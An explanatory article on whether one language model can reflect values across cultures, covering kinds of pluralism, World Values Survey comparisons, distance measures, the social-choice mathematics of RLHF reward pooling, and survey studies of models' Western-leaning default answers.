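# Can one general-purpose language model reflect the values and cultures of people across languages?

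## What it means for one model to reflect many cultures

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply to what users type. Companies offer the same general-purpose model to people in many countries and languages, who ask it about marriage, religion, politics and manners. People differ on these matters, both between countries and within them. Researchers who study *cultural alignment* measure how closely a model's answers match those of people in a given country or group, usually by comparing them with survey responses. They first have to decide what counts as a good match.

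Suppose users in China, Chile and the Netherlands each ask the same model whether adult children have a duty to look after their ailing parents. Public opinion on this differs between the three countries. In a 2018 national survey in China, 62% of respondents agreed strongly that children have this duty and another 36% agreed, according to the raw counts in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry *World Values Survey* (2023). The same source shows that in Chile that year, 24% agreed strongly, 41% agreed, 18% were undecided and 16% were opposed. In the Netherlands only 16% agreed at all, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post Christian Europe*.

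The model could give all three users the same reply, with the arguments for and against such a duty. It could find out where each user lives and answer as people there tend to. Or it could take one side in each conversation, so that over thousands of conversations its answers split in the same proportions as opinion in a given country. Each of these might fairly be called reflecting people's values, and a model that did one of them well could do the others badly.

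### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) named and defined these possibilities. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) still uses those names to sort 70 works.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting every reasonable answer to a contested question. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers meet that standard. Too narrow a range might leave out the majority Dutch view of parental care, and with too wide a range the model presents fringe claims as serious ones.

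*Steerable pluralism* means faithfully taking a particular perspective when asked to. The model receives a question together with an attribute, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value, and its reply has to follow from that attribute. A model's *default answer* is the one it gives when the prompt names no country, group or point of view. Wu and Bodhwani point out that adding "in Chile" to the prompt may well change that answer without bringing it closer to the answers Chileans give. They propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and those of real respondents before and after the instruction, and checking that it shrinks. Broad attributes also encourage stereotypes, and with them *flattening*, the loss of the variety of answers found within a group or between groups.

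*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it. With x for the question, y for an answer and g for the group, the condition is

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

If a model that met this condition for Chile were asked about parental care a thousand times, it would agree strongly about 240 times and disagree about 160 times. This suits a social scientist testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents, but it suits customer support poorly, an example Sorensen and colleagues give. The condition also doesn't filter out harmful opinions, so the model would express them as often as people hold them.

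A model that succeeds at one of these can fail at the others, and sometimes success at one makes another impossible. A model that gives every user all the reasonable answers cannot also give single answers at the rate people give them. A model that answers convincingly as a Chilean when asked may still give typically Dutch answers to a Chilean who doesn't mention Chile. A model can also match a population's overall answers while misjudging every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A, and a model that swaps the two percentages. The model matches the combined population exactly, since both choose A half the time, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

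A model's answers should vary only as much as the opinions of the people it represents. Since 98% of the Chinese respondents agreed about parental care, a good model of Chinese opinion should give nearly unanimous answers to that question.

### Language, country, culture and the individual

Much depends on how the group g is defined. Researchers usually define it as a country, because survey data is collected by country. But unless the user says more, the model has only the language of the prompt, which doesn't identify a country. A question in Spanish about an ageing mother may come from Santiago, Madrid or Los Angeles. Countries don't correspond neatly to cultures either, since religious and linguistic communities cross borders and most countries contain several of them.

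None of these labels determines what a particular person thinks. In Chile, about a quarter of respondents agreed strongly that children owe their parents care and about one in six disagreed, so nationality alone gives a model little basis for predicting a Chilean user's view. Fitting replies to one user, known as personalization, is therefore a separate task from representing a country. A model could please each of its users and still give a badly skewed picture of their country, or it could just as easily represent the country accurately without pleasing each user.

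### The World Values Survey and its map

To estimate P_human for many countries, researchers need answers to the same questions from people in each country. The most common source is the World Values Survey (WVS), a series of repeated national surveys in almost 100 countries. It began in 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, and covers topics including religion, family, work, politics and tolerance. *Cultural values*, a study of self-reported health, uses a file that merges the WVS with its sister project, the European Values Study (EVS), and reports that samples in it usually include at least 1,000 people per country and wave. For 2017 to 2022, the two projects' joint data include 102 surveys with more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions, according to the EVS's *New dataset versions*.

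The next wave started in January 2024 and, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, is due to finish at the end of 2028. So a researcher who tests a 2026 model against the joint data is comparing it with answers people gave four to nine years earlier.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed this material into a map with two axes. They derived the axes from ten survey indicators using factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, which the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains as how important religious doctrine is in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and concerns how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin, so the question about ageing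 parents is closely related to it. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, gives Egypt, Morocco and Qatar as examples of societies high in traditional and survival values, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway as examples of societies high in secular-rational and self-expression values.

A researcher can put the same ten questions to a language model and plot it as though it were one more country. The resulting map is easy to read but may oversimplify. Its two axes account for a little over 70% of the variation between countries on those ten indicators, and showing each country as a single dot averages away its internal disagreement. Some scholars object that the map fits East Asian attitudes badly. The World Values Survey also describes the general drift of countries towards the secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression", but many people in the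 opposite corner would not call it progress. A model's position on the map does not show whether its values are good.

### How far apart are two sets of answers?

Comparing whole distributions takes a measure of distance, and the simplest is *total variation distance*. For each possible answer, take the gap between the two shares, ignore the sign, add the gaps up and halve the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

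The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. Of the Chileans who answered the question about parental care (ten did not), 24% agreed strongly, 42% agreed, 18% were in the middle, 14% disagreed and 2% disagreed strongly. An imaginary model that always replies "agree" would differ from these shares by 24, 58, 18, 14 and 2 points. Half the sum of these gaps is 58 points, so the distance is 0.58. The model would have to change 58 of every 100 replies to match Chile, even though "agree" is the most common Chilean answer. The distance between the Chinese and Chilean respondents is 0.38, so on this measure China is closer to Chile than the model is, because the model never varies its answer.

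The distance between a model's answers and a group's can be small even when the model makes a serious omission. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three answers, and a model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer chosen by one person in ten.

Total variation also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. That matters on an agreement scale, because "disagree" is closer to "strongly disagree" than "agree strongly" is. *Wasserstein distance* accounts for order by measuring how much of one distribution has to move, and how many steps, to match the other. In the WVS's sixth wave, interviewers asked more than 86,000 people whether children suffer when their mother works for pay, and Voxdash's *When a mother works for pay, the children suffer* gives the pooled result on a four-point scale.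 The two models below are invented.

| Share of answers (%) | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16.4 | 31.0 | 39.6 | 13.0 |
| Model A | 16.4 | 31.0 | 52.6 | 0 |
| Model B | 29.4 | 31.0 | 39.6 | 0 |

Neither model assigns any share to "strongly disagree", the answer 13% of people gave. Model A moves that 13% to the answer one step away, and Model B moves it to the far end of the scale, three steps away. The total variation distance is 0.13 in both cases, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.13 × 1 = 0.13 for Model A and 0.13 × 3 = 0.39 for Model B. Rescaling the answer scale to a length of one divides both Wasserstein distances by three, so distances from different papers are comparable only if they use the same units.

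Researchers also have to choose how to measure the model's answers. They may sample many replies, read the probability that the model assigns to each option, or ask it to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods measure different quantities.

### Where a model's answers come from

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training penalises the model for giving low probability to whatever came next, so it does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that the model learns to give an answer about as often as internet users give it. Pretraining thus pushes the model towards a kind of distributional pluralism, but the population it reflects is whoever wrote the training text. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections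 and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of those writers do not know they contributed.

A pretrained model continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, on human or AI preferences, and on reasoning tasks. The usual post-training methods do not reward a model for giving each answer as often as it naturally occurs. Whoever writes the sample responses also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a helpful assistant takes a side on parental care at all.

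One widely used form of post-training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The model generates several replies to a prompt, and paid annotators rate or rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Sorensen and colleagues note that this procedure assumes there is an average preference worth fitting and that disagreement around it is noise. Ziems and colleagues observe that project managers and clients often choose which values the annotators should prioritise.

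### How the concern arose

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a large data set is not necessarily diverse, because text from people with dominant views is more likely to survive each step of collection. Young people and people in richer countries are more likely to have internet access. Harassment and uneven moderation drive some groups off the large sites. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67% of American users were men. For GPT-3, it filtered a huge web archive with a classifier that favoured pages resembling that earlier collection, along with Wikipedia and books. Many of the paper's examples concern groups within the United States and Britain. It examined what goes into a model and did not compare a model's answers with those of people in any country.

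*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GPT-3 kept the values expressed in texts it summarised. Over 93% of the model's training data was in English, and French came second with 1.8%. The team, whose members had lived in more than ten countries between them, used texts that each expressed a clear value. GPT-3 summarised a passage of Australian firearms law as a warning about lost liberties. In the World Values Survey, 69.5% of Americans ranked freedom above security, compared with 51.2% of Australians. An official French report on secularism became hostile to Muslims in summary, which the team linked to American views of religious freedom. In almost every batch of three to five runs, at least one summary changed the value, though the change was often smaller when an American had written the text.

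This was exploratory work. The researchers picked the texts and judged the summaries themselves, and they published no overall rate. Some of the failures look more like incompetence than American values: GPT-3 could barely handle Lithuanian, and it summarised a French passage by Simone de Beauvoir as a call to rape. The phrase "American accent" has lasted, though. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), looking back on the study, defines it as the model's "normative centre of gravity". Small batches of summaries could not establish whether newer models have such a centre, or where it lies.

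### The harms at issue

The most obvious harm is worse service. If a woman in Chengdu asks how to arrange care for her father and the advice assumes a Dutch view of family duty, she gets a less useful answer than a woman in Utrecht would. Misrepresentation is a separate problem because it can hurt people who never use the model. When a student asks what Chileans think about caring for parents, a model that says they all see it as a duty leaves out the one in six who disagreed. The distances calculated above are direct evidence about misrepresentation. They are much weaker evidence about service, which researchers have to study through real conversations and their results.

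Homogenization works more slowly. When many people draft, summarise and seek advice with the same model, its defaults can spread into their writing, and from there into the text that trains later models. Johnson and colleagues feared that a feedback loop of this kind would drown out the beliefs of minorities. Bender and colleagues used the term "value-lock" for a related risk, that systems trained on old text will entrench attitudes that a society is in the middle of changing. Both can happen even when each answer is reasonable. If everyone got the same sensible reply about ageing parents, for example, the range of opinion could still narrow.

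## Theory: what happens when disagreeing groups share one training signal

RLHF combines many raters' judgments into one score per reply, then trains the model towards high-scoring replies. This causes little trouble when raters want the same thing, such as a correct sum, but when their values differ, the procedure has to favour some views over others, often without anyone having chosen which. The mathematics of the standard method is simple enough that we can calculate whose views gain and by how much.

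### From ratings to a single score

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score r and takes the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B to be

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Developers fit the scores so that these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

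Take the question about ageing parents again. Reply A tells the user that adult children have a duty to look after them, while reply B calls it a kindness but not a duty. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting scores make the probability 0.7, which gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked A seven times out of ten, so a single score cannot represent two groups that disagree.

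### How 70% becomes nearly everyone

Developers then adjust the model to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the *policy*, the probability the model assigns to each possible reply to a prompt. π_ref is the policy of the reference model, a copy from before this stage of training. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β controls how strongly training penalizes that change. With a small β, training pushes harder towards replies that score well.

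Suppose there are only these two replies, and the reference model gives each of them half the time. Let p be the trained model's probability of giving A. At the optimum, a further shift towards A would cost as much in penalty as it gains in reward:

0.85 = β · ln(p / (1 − p)), so p / (1 − p) = (7/3)^(1/β)

For any number of replies and any reference model, the solution is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). The table applies it to three cases.

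| Raters who prefer A | Reference model gives A | Trained model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split exactly, which looks like distributional pluralism, but only if the reference model is even. If the reference model gives A only a fifth of the time, the trained model gives it 37% of the time with the same raters. At β = 0.1, the reference hardly matters, and the view of 30% of raters almost disappears. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case *preference collapse*.

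Without any penalty, the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, however small that majority is. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is unstable, because when raters are almost evenly divided, a few of them changing their minds can switch the model from always giving answer A to always giving answer B.

These figures describe the exact optimum for a choice between two fixed replies. Training may stop well short of that optimum, and real replies can be worded in many ways, so the calculation indicates the direction of the pressure more reliably than its size. Researchers have also observed a loss of variety in trained models.

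Minority preferences can also be lost earlier, when the data are prepared. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that many prominent developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before they fit the reward. If raters split 70–30 in favor of A, the data then show only that A won, and no later setting can recover how many raters preferred B.

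### Pooling is not majority rule

The pooled score always favours the majority when there are two replies, but may not when there are three. Suppose a third reply, C, tells the user that the state should provide the care. If 51% of raters rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 49% rank them B, C, A, then most raters prefer A to both B and C, yet B gets the highest score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that reward learning of this kind ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A reply's count is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged across the alternatives. B has the highest count, 74.5%, because 49% of raters prefer it to A and all of them prefer it to C. A's count is 51% and C's is 24.5%.

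The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, no small change to a reply's score can improve the match with the data. This requires the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for each reply to equal the reply's average win rate among the raters, which is its Borda count. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, replies with higher Borda counts must have higher scores. Solving these equations for the three replies puts B about 0.71 above A, and C about 0.80 below A. If the reference model is equally likely to give each reply and β = 0.1, the trained model would give A, the first choice of most raters, less than once in a thousand replies.

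The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model free to give each reply any score. The outcome is less predictable without these assumptions. If C had not been in the pool, A would have won. Adding several paraphrases of C, which language models readily produce in large numbers, increases B's lead even though no rater's opinion has changed. Real reward models also score all replies with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes constructed cases in which such a model ranks one reply above another that every rater preferred.

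Borda count tends to reward compromise. "A kindness but not a duty" may well be the best single reply for a mixed audience, but it poorly represents a population in which 51% put duty first. Borda count can also favour bland replies over ones with strong supporters and strong opponents.

It also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and find information about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for poor students, mildly tiresome. Raters from poor families badly need that information, but every rater's vote counts the same, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The same problem would arise with a remark that most users find harmless but a religious minority finds deeply offensive.

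A better algorithm can't fix this in general, because the comparisons lack the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that different populations can produce identical comparisons while differing in which reply has the higher average benefit. An even split could come from two strongly opposed groups or from people who don't mind either way. Asking each rater for more than one comparison can help distinguish these cases, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. But giving more weight to strong feelings would also give fanatics more influence.

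Raters can gain by lying. If the 51% who favour A falsely rank B last, B's count drops to 49%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 51%.

### What the impossibility theorem establishes

Chakraborty and colleagues asked how badly a pooled reward must fit a particular group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write φ* for the parameters of the pooled reward and φ_u for those of the reward that would suit group u. They show that

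‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

η(u) is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the features from which the reward model computes its scores. The bound grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. In the simplest case, where 70% of raters always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, the pooled probability of 0.7 is 0.3 away from the larger group's and 0.7 away from the smaller group's. A further theorem turns the mismatch in rewards into a shortfall in how well the trained model serves the group by the group's own standard.

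The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that data are unlimited, and that one group stands further from some other group than all the rest do. These are strong assumptions, but the core of the result hardly depends on them. If two groups want opposite replies to the same prompt, one fixed set of probabilities cannot be ideal for both. Also, η(u) refers to feedback, so a country of 200 million people has almost no weight if hardly any of the raters live there.

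In their experiments, they used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the raters' choices. With equal numbers from each group, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the first group's choices and 67% of the second's. When the second group outnumbered the first ten to one, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, worse than guessing, and rose to 72% for the second. Simulated raters are probably more consistent than people, so the preferences of real groups may differ less clearly.

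Sometimes no set of scores fits even the pooled preferences. Suppose three equal groups rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A would each have to be ln 2, but they always add up to zero. The best fit scores all three replies equally. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that giving the reward model a richer representation of the replies does not solve this problem. The model can distinguish more replies and so fit some preferences better, but the added detail can also expose more cycles like this one. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

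### Other ways to combine the same votes

Chakraborty and colleagues propose replacing the average with a *max-min* rule, which trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. To sort raters into groups, their method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. It then repeatedly identifies the worst-off group and improves the policy for that group.

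In one of their tests, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while the max-min version produced reviews that were positive and short. Both groups could be satisfied because those preferences are compatible, but a reply cannot both affirm and deny a duty to one's parents. If each group only cares about getting its preferred reply, max-min gives each reply half the time, whether the minority is 30% of raters or 1%. Someone therefore has to decide which groups count, including whether to leave out some values altogether.

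*Population-proportional* alignment aims to make each reply's frequency proportional to the share of people who rank it first. Comparisons alone do not always reveal that share. Suppose one population is split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and another is split evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B. Every comparison comes out at 50–50 in both populations, but nobody ranks B first in the one, while half the people do in the other. Kim and colleagues therefore use upper limits on the shares. The share of people who rank a reply first cannot exceed the reply's lowest support in any comparison, and their method gives replies in proportion to these limits. For the 51–49 population above, the limits are 51%, 49% and 0%, which happen to be the true shares.

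Making recommendations proportional can make them less popular. Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary RLHF recommended films that beat a random pick 78% of the time, but gave no chance to some films that had supporters. The proportional method's recommendations beat a random pick 60% of the time, and every film got at least 49% of its fair share. The method did much worse when used to train a small language model on invented questions about favourite colours. The least favoured colour got only 9% of its fair share, though ordinary preference training gave it practically nothing.

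*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several weighted reward models instead of one. For every pair of replies, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one reply should equal the share of raters who prefer it. The paper proves that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error one will accept. On four data sets, just two to four reward models matched the raters' votes better than any single one could. The comparison somewhat favors the group, because it counts a single reward model's preference as all or nothing, so a single model cannot represent a 70–30 split.

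Each reward model then yields its own policy. A developer can show users replies from all the policies (Overton pluralism), pick the policy that suits a user (steerable pluralism), or draw one at random according to the weights (distributional pluralism).

The next table applies four rules to the 51–49 population with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. For max-min, it assumes a rater's satisfaction is 2 for their first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their last. *Nash learning* uses no scores and searches for a policy whose replies no rival policy can beat in a majority of comparisons.

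| Rule | A: a duty | B: a kindness | C: the state's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (Borda count) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Max-min | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Population-proportional | 51% | 49% | 0% |

The raters are the same in every row. Their votes determine what the model should say only once someone chooses a rule for combining them, and a company that uses the standard method has chosen one, whether or not it meant to. Dropping the single score does not by itself protect a minority, as Nash learning shows.

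### One model is not one policy for everyone

The theorems rule out one *unconditioned* policy that suits everyone when groups disagree. In all of them, the reward depends on the prompt and the reply, and not separately on who is asking, so they apply when people with different views send the same prompt. Max-min training does not remove this limit, since it still produces one set of probabilities for all. The theorems do not rule out a single model that serves disagreeing groups, because a prompt can include the earlier conversation, a stated country or a user's settings, and the model can answer each version differently.

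Suppose three quarters of the raters belong to a group in which 90% prefer A, and the other quarter belong to a group in which only 10% prefer A. Overall, 70% of raters prefer A, as before. If the prompt identifies the group and the reward model learns from each group's ratings separately, the reward gap becomes ln 9 in favour of A for the larger group and ln 9 in favour of B for the smaller one. With an even reference and β = 1, a single model can then give A 90% of the time to the larger group and 10% of the time to the smaller one.

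But conditioning does not prevent the narrowing. At β = 0.1, the model almost always gives the larger group A and the smaller group B, so its answers no longer reflect the tenth of each group that disagrees. A model trained this way could answer differently for China and Chile while still treating all Chileans as alike.

The signal also has to be accurate enough. Suppose the model infers a user's group from the language of the prompt, and does so correctly 70% of the time for members of both groups. Because the larger group is three times the size, its members still send 56% of the prompts that appear to come from the smaller one. Among the people sending those prompts, 55% prefer A, so users whom the system labels as the minority still get the majority's answer more often than not. In this example, the signal must be right more than 75% of the time for most of the users labelled as the minority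 to prefer B. A language as widely spoken as Spanish might not identify a user's group that reliably.

Developers also need to record where each rater comes from, because otherwise the reward model cannot learn that the answer should depend on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such unrecorded influences *hidden context* and offer a way to detect them, by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on a public data set in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated scores with the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% with the harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53% with the two combined. A drop like that is a sign that the data mix different standards, but it does not identify the groups or show what each of them wants.

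Learning what each group wants requires ratings from its members, and dividing people into finer groups leaves fewer ratings for each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note that even raters who match on every recorded trait can disagree sharply. They also doubt that instructing one model to adopt a viewpoint is enough, since models often respond with stereotypes. Experiments can test this objection, which concerns one technique and does not show that the task is impossible.

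Even perfect knowledge of every user would not settle what a model should do when one decision affects people who disagree. If a brother in Santiago and a sister in Utrecht ask one assistant to plan their mother's care but want different things, it can't give both of them the plan they would like best. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study decisions that affect several people at once, assuming that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features. A system could maximise total satisfaction, with or without a cap on the harm to any one person, or it could protect whoever would fare worst. It could also follow one person chosen at random, which gives neither sibling a reason to misstate their wishes but may leave the sibling who isn't chosen with a plan they hate.

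## Survey comparisons: whose answers a model gives by default

The equations for RLHF don't show whose views gain influence in commercial models. To find out, researchers give a model a questionnaire that thousands of people have already answered. The prompt doesn't name a country, so the model gives its default answers, and the researchers look for the population whose answers are most similar.

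### GPT on the Inglehart–Welzel map

The best-known study of this kind is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the ten questions used for the Inglehart–Welzel map, and placed each model on the map as if it were a country. *PNAS Nexus* published the final version in September 2024.

Eight of the questions ask for a simple rating or choice. They cover how happy the respondent is, whether most people can be trusted, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, whether the respondent has signed a petition, how important God is, how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, and how proud the respondent is of their nationality. In the ninth, respondents choose two goals for their country from a list of four, such as keeping order or protecting free speech. In the last,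 they choose up to five qualities children should learn, such as obedience, independence or religious faith.

The team first rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses collected between 2005 and 2022. They standardised each answer, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale and a yes-or-no question count on equal terms. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, then gave them two weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much of the variation between people as two sums can. Two fixed formulas convert these sums, PC1 and PC2, into the units of the published map:

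survival to self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

traditional to secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. Five countries lacked valid answers to at least one question, which left 107 countries and territories.

The team then gave the models the same questionnaire. Each prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and included an instruction to reply with a score or an option and give no reasons. The team set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model nearly always gave its most probable answer. They repeated the questions with nine other openings, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", except on GPT-3, which OpenAI retired before they could do so. Finally, they standardised the models' answers using the human averages and standard deviations and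 applied the same weights. If people rated the importance of God at 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, a model's answer of 1 would be standardised to −2.

| Model | Nearest country | Distance to it | Distance to Jordan, the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden | 0.24 | 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | Australia | 0.86 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands | 0.21 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | Finland | 0.20 | 4.10 |

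All five models fell on the self-expression side, near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, with no steady trend from one release to the next. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4 Turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 stayed close to the world average. GPT-4o's average distance from a country was 2.42 units, and naming the country in the prompt cut this to 1.57. Naming a country tests a different ability, describing a stated population, which *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) and *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) examine in newer models.

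GPT-4o was told to answer as an average human being, but it answered like a Finn, even though the average human being would fall near the middle of the map. Perhaps the model represents the average person as Nordic, or perhaps it didn't follow the instruction and gave the answers its training favours in an assistant. Either would matter to a user in Amman, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

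The map's two axes capture most of the variation between countries, but Tao and colleagues found that they account for only 39% of the variation between individual respondents. Two sets of answers can have the same position on the map and still differ on questions about God or abortion.

### Which Americans, and which countries

Other early studies compared answers question by question. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. Its data set, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. The researchers took the probability that a model assigned to each option, measured the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and people's answers, and converted it into a score on which 1 is a perfect match. All 60 groups resembled the American public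 more closely than any of the models did.

Which Americans a model's answers resembled depended on its training. Models with only pretraining came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, and to Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models with human-feedback training came closest to liberal, well-educated, well-off and non-religious people. That roughly fits OpenAI's description of its annotators, who were mostly young and college-educated. The gaps were modest. One of the later models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for similarity to liberals and 0.661 for similarity to very conservative people. Even this model's answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

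On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, exaggerating the typical Democratic view. One would expect RLHF with a weak penalty to narrow the answers this way, but the comparison did not isolate the cause.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the WVS. They tested one model made by their employer, Anthropic. Its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but could still differ widely from them. The model gave a probability of 1.35% to the answer that a strong economy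 matters more than a good democracy, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Changing the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, so the shift that Santurkar and colleagues saw in OpenAI's models may not occur in all models.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, sampled 1,000 replies from GPT to each World Values Survey question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Answers from the United States and Uruguay were closest to GPT's, and those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, the more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less its answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). The team described GPT's answers as WEIRD, psychologists' acronym for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and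 Democratic. On some dimensions, however, GPT differed from every population, including Western ones.

These studies agree that models lean Western but disagree about which country they are closest to. The choice of questions probably explains some of the disagreement. *Measuring the Machine* points out that on the ten map questions, the United States lies closer to the survival side than Australia and the Nordic countries do. A model's answers can therefore be closest to Finland's on the map and closest to those of the United States on the full WVS questionnaire. The "American accent" that researchers attributed to GPT-3's summaries is at best a rough description of this Western lean.

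### Newer models

The models tested by 2026 were much better, but they still showed this lean. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 with people in 66 countries and regions, using 144 WVS questions in English. They asked each model what percentage of answers should go to each option, and scored the match the same way Santurkar and colleagues had.

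GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. By country, the scores for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, ranged from 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile down to 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. It did not match China especially well. On a question with four ordered answers, a score of 0.897 means that the typical reply would have to move about a third of a step to match the population, and 0.786 means almost two thirds of a step.

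A model can score well on a country just by giving middling answers, if that country's opinions lie near the world average. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the answers of all the countries and checked how well this average matched each one. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better. But the average was a better match than the model for most countries, including Chile, which ranked second on the raw scores.

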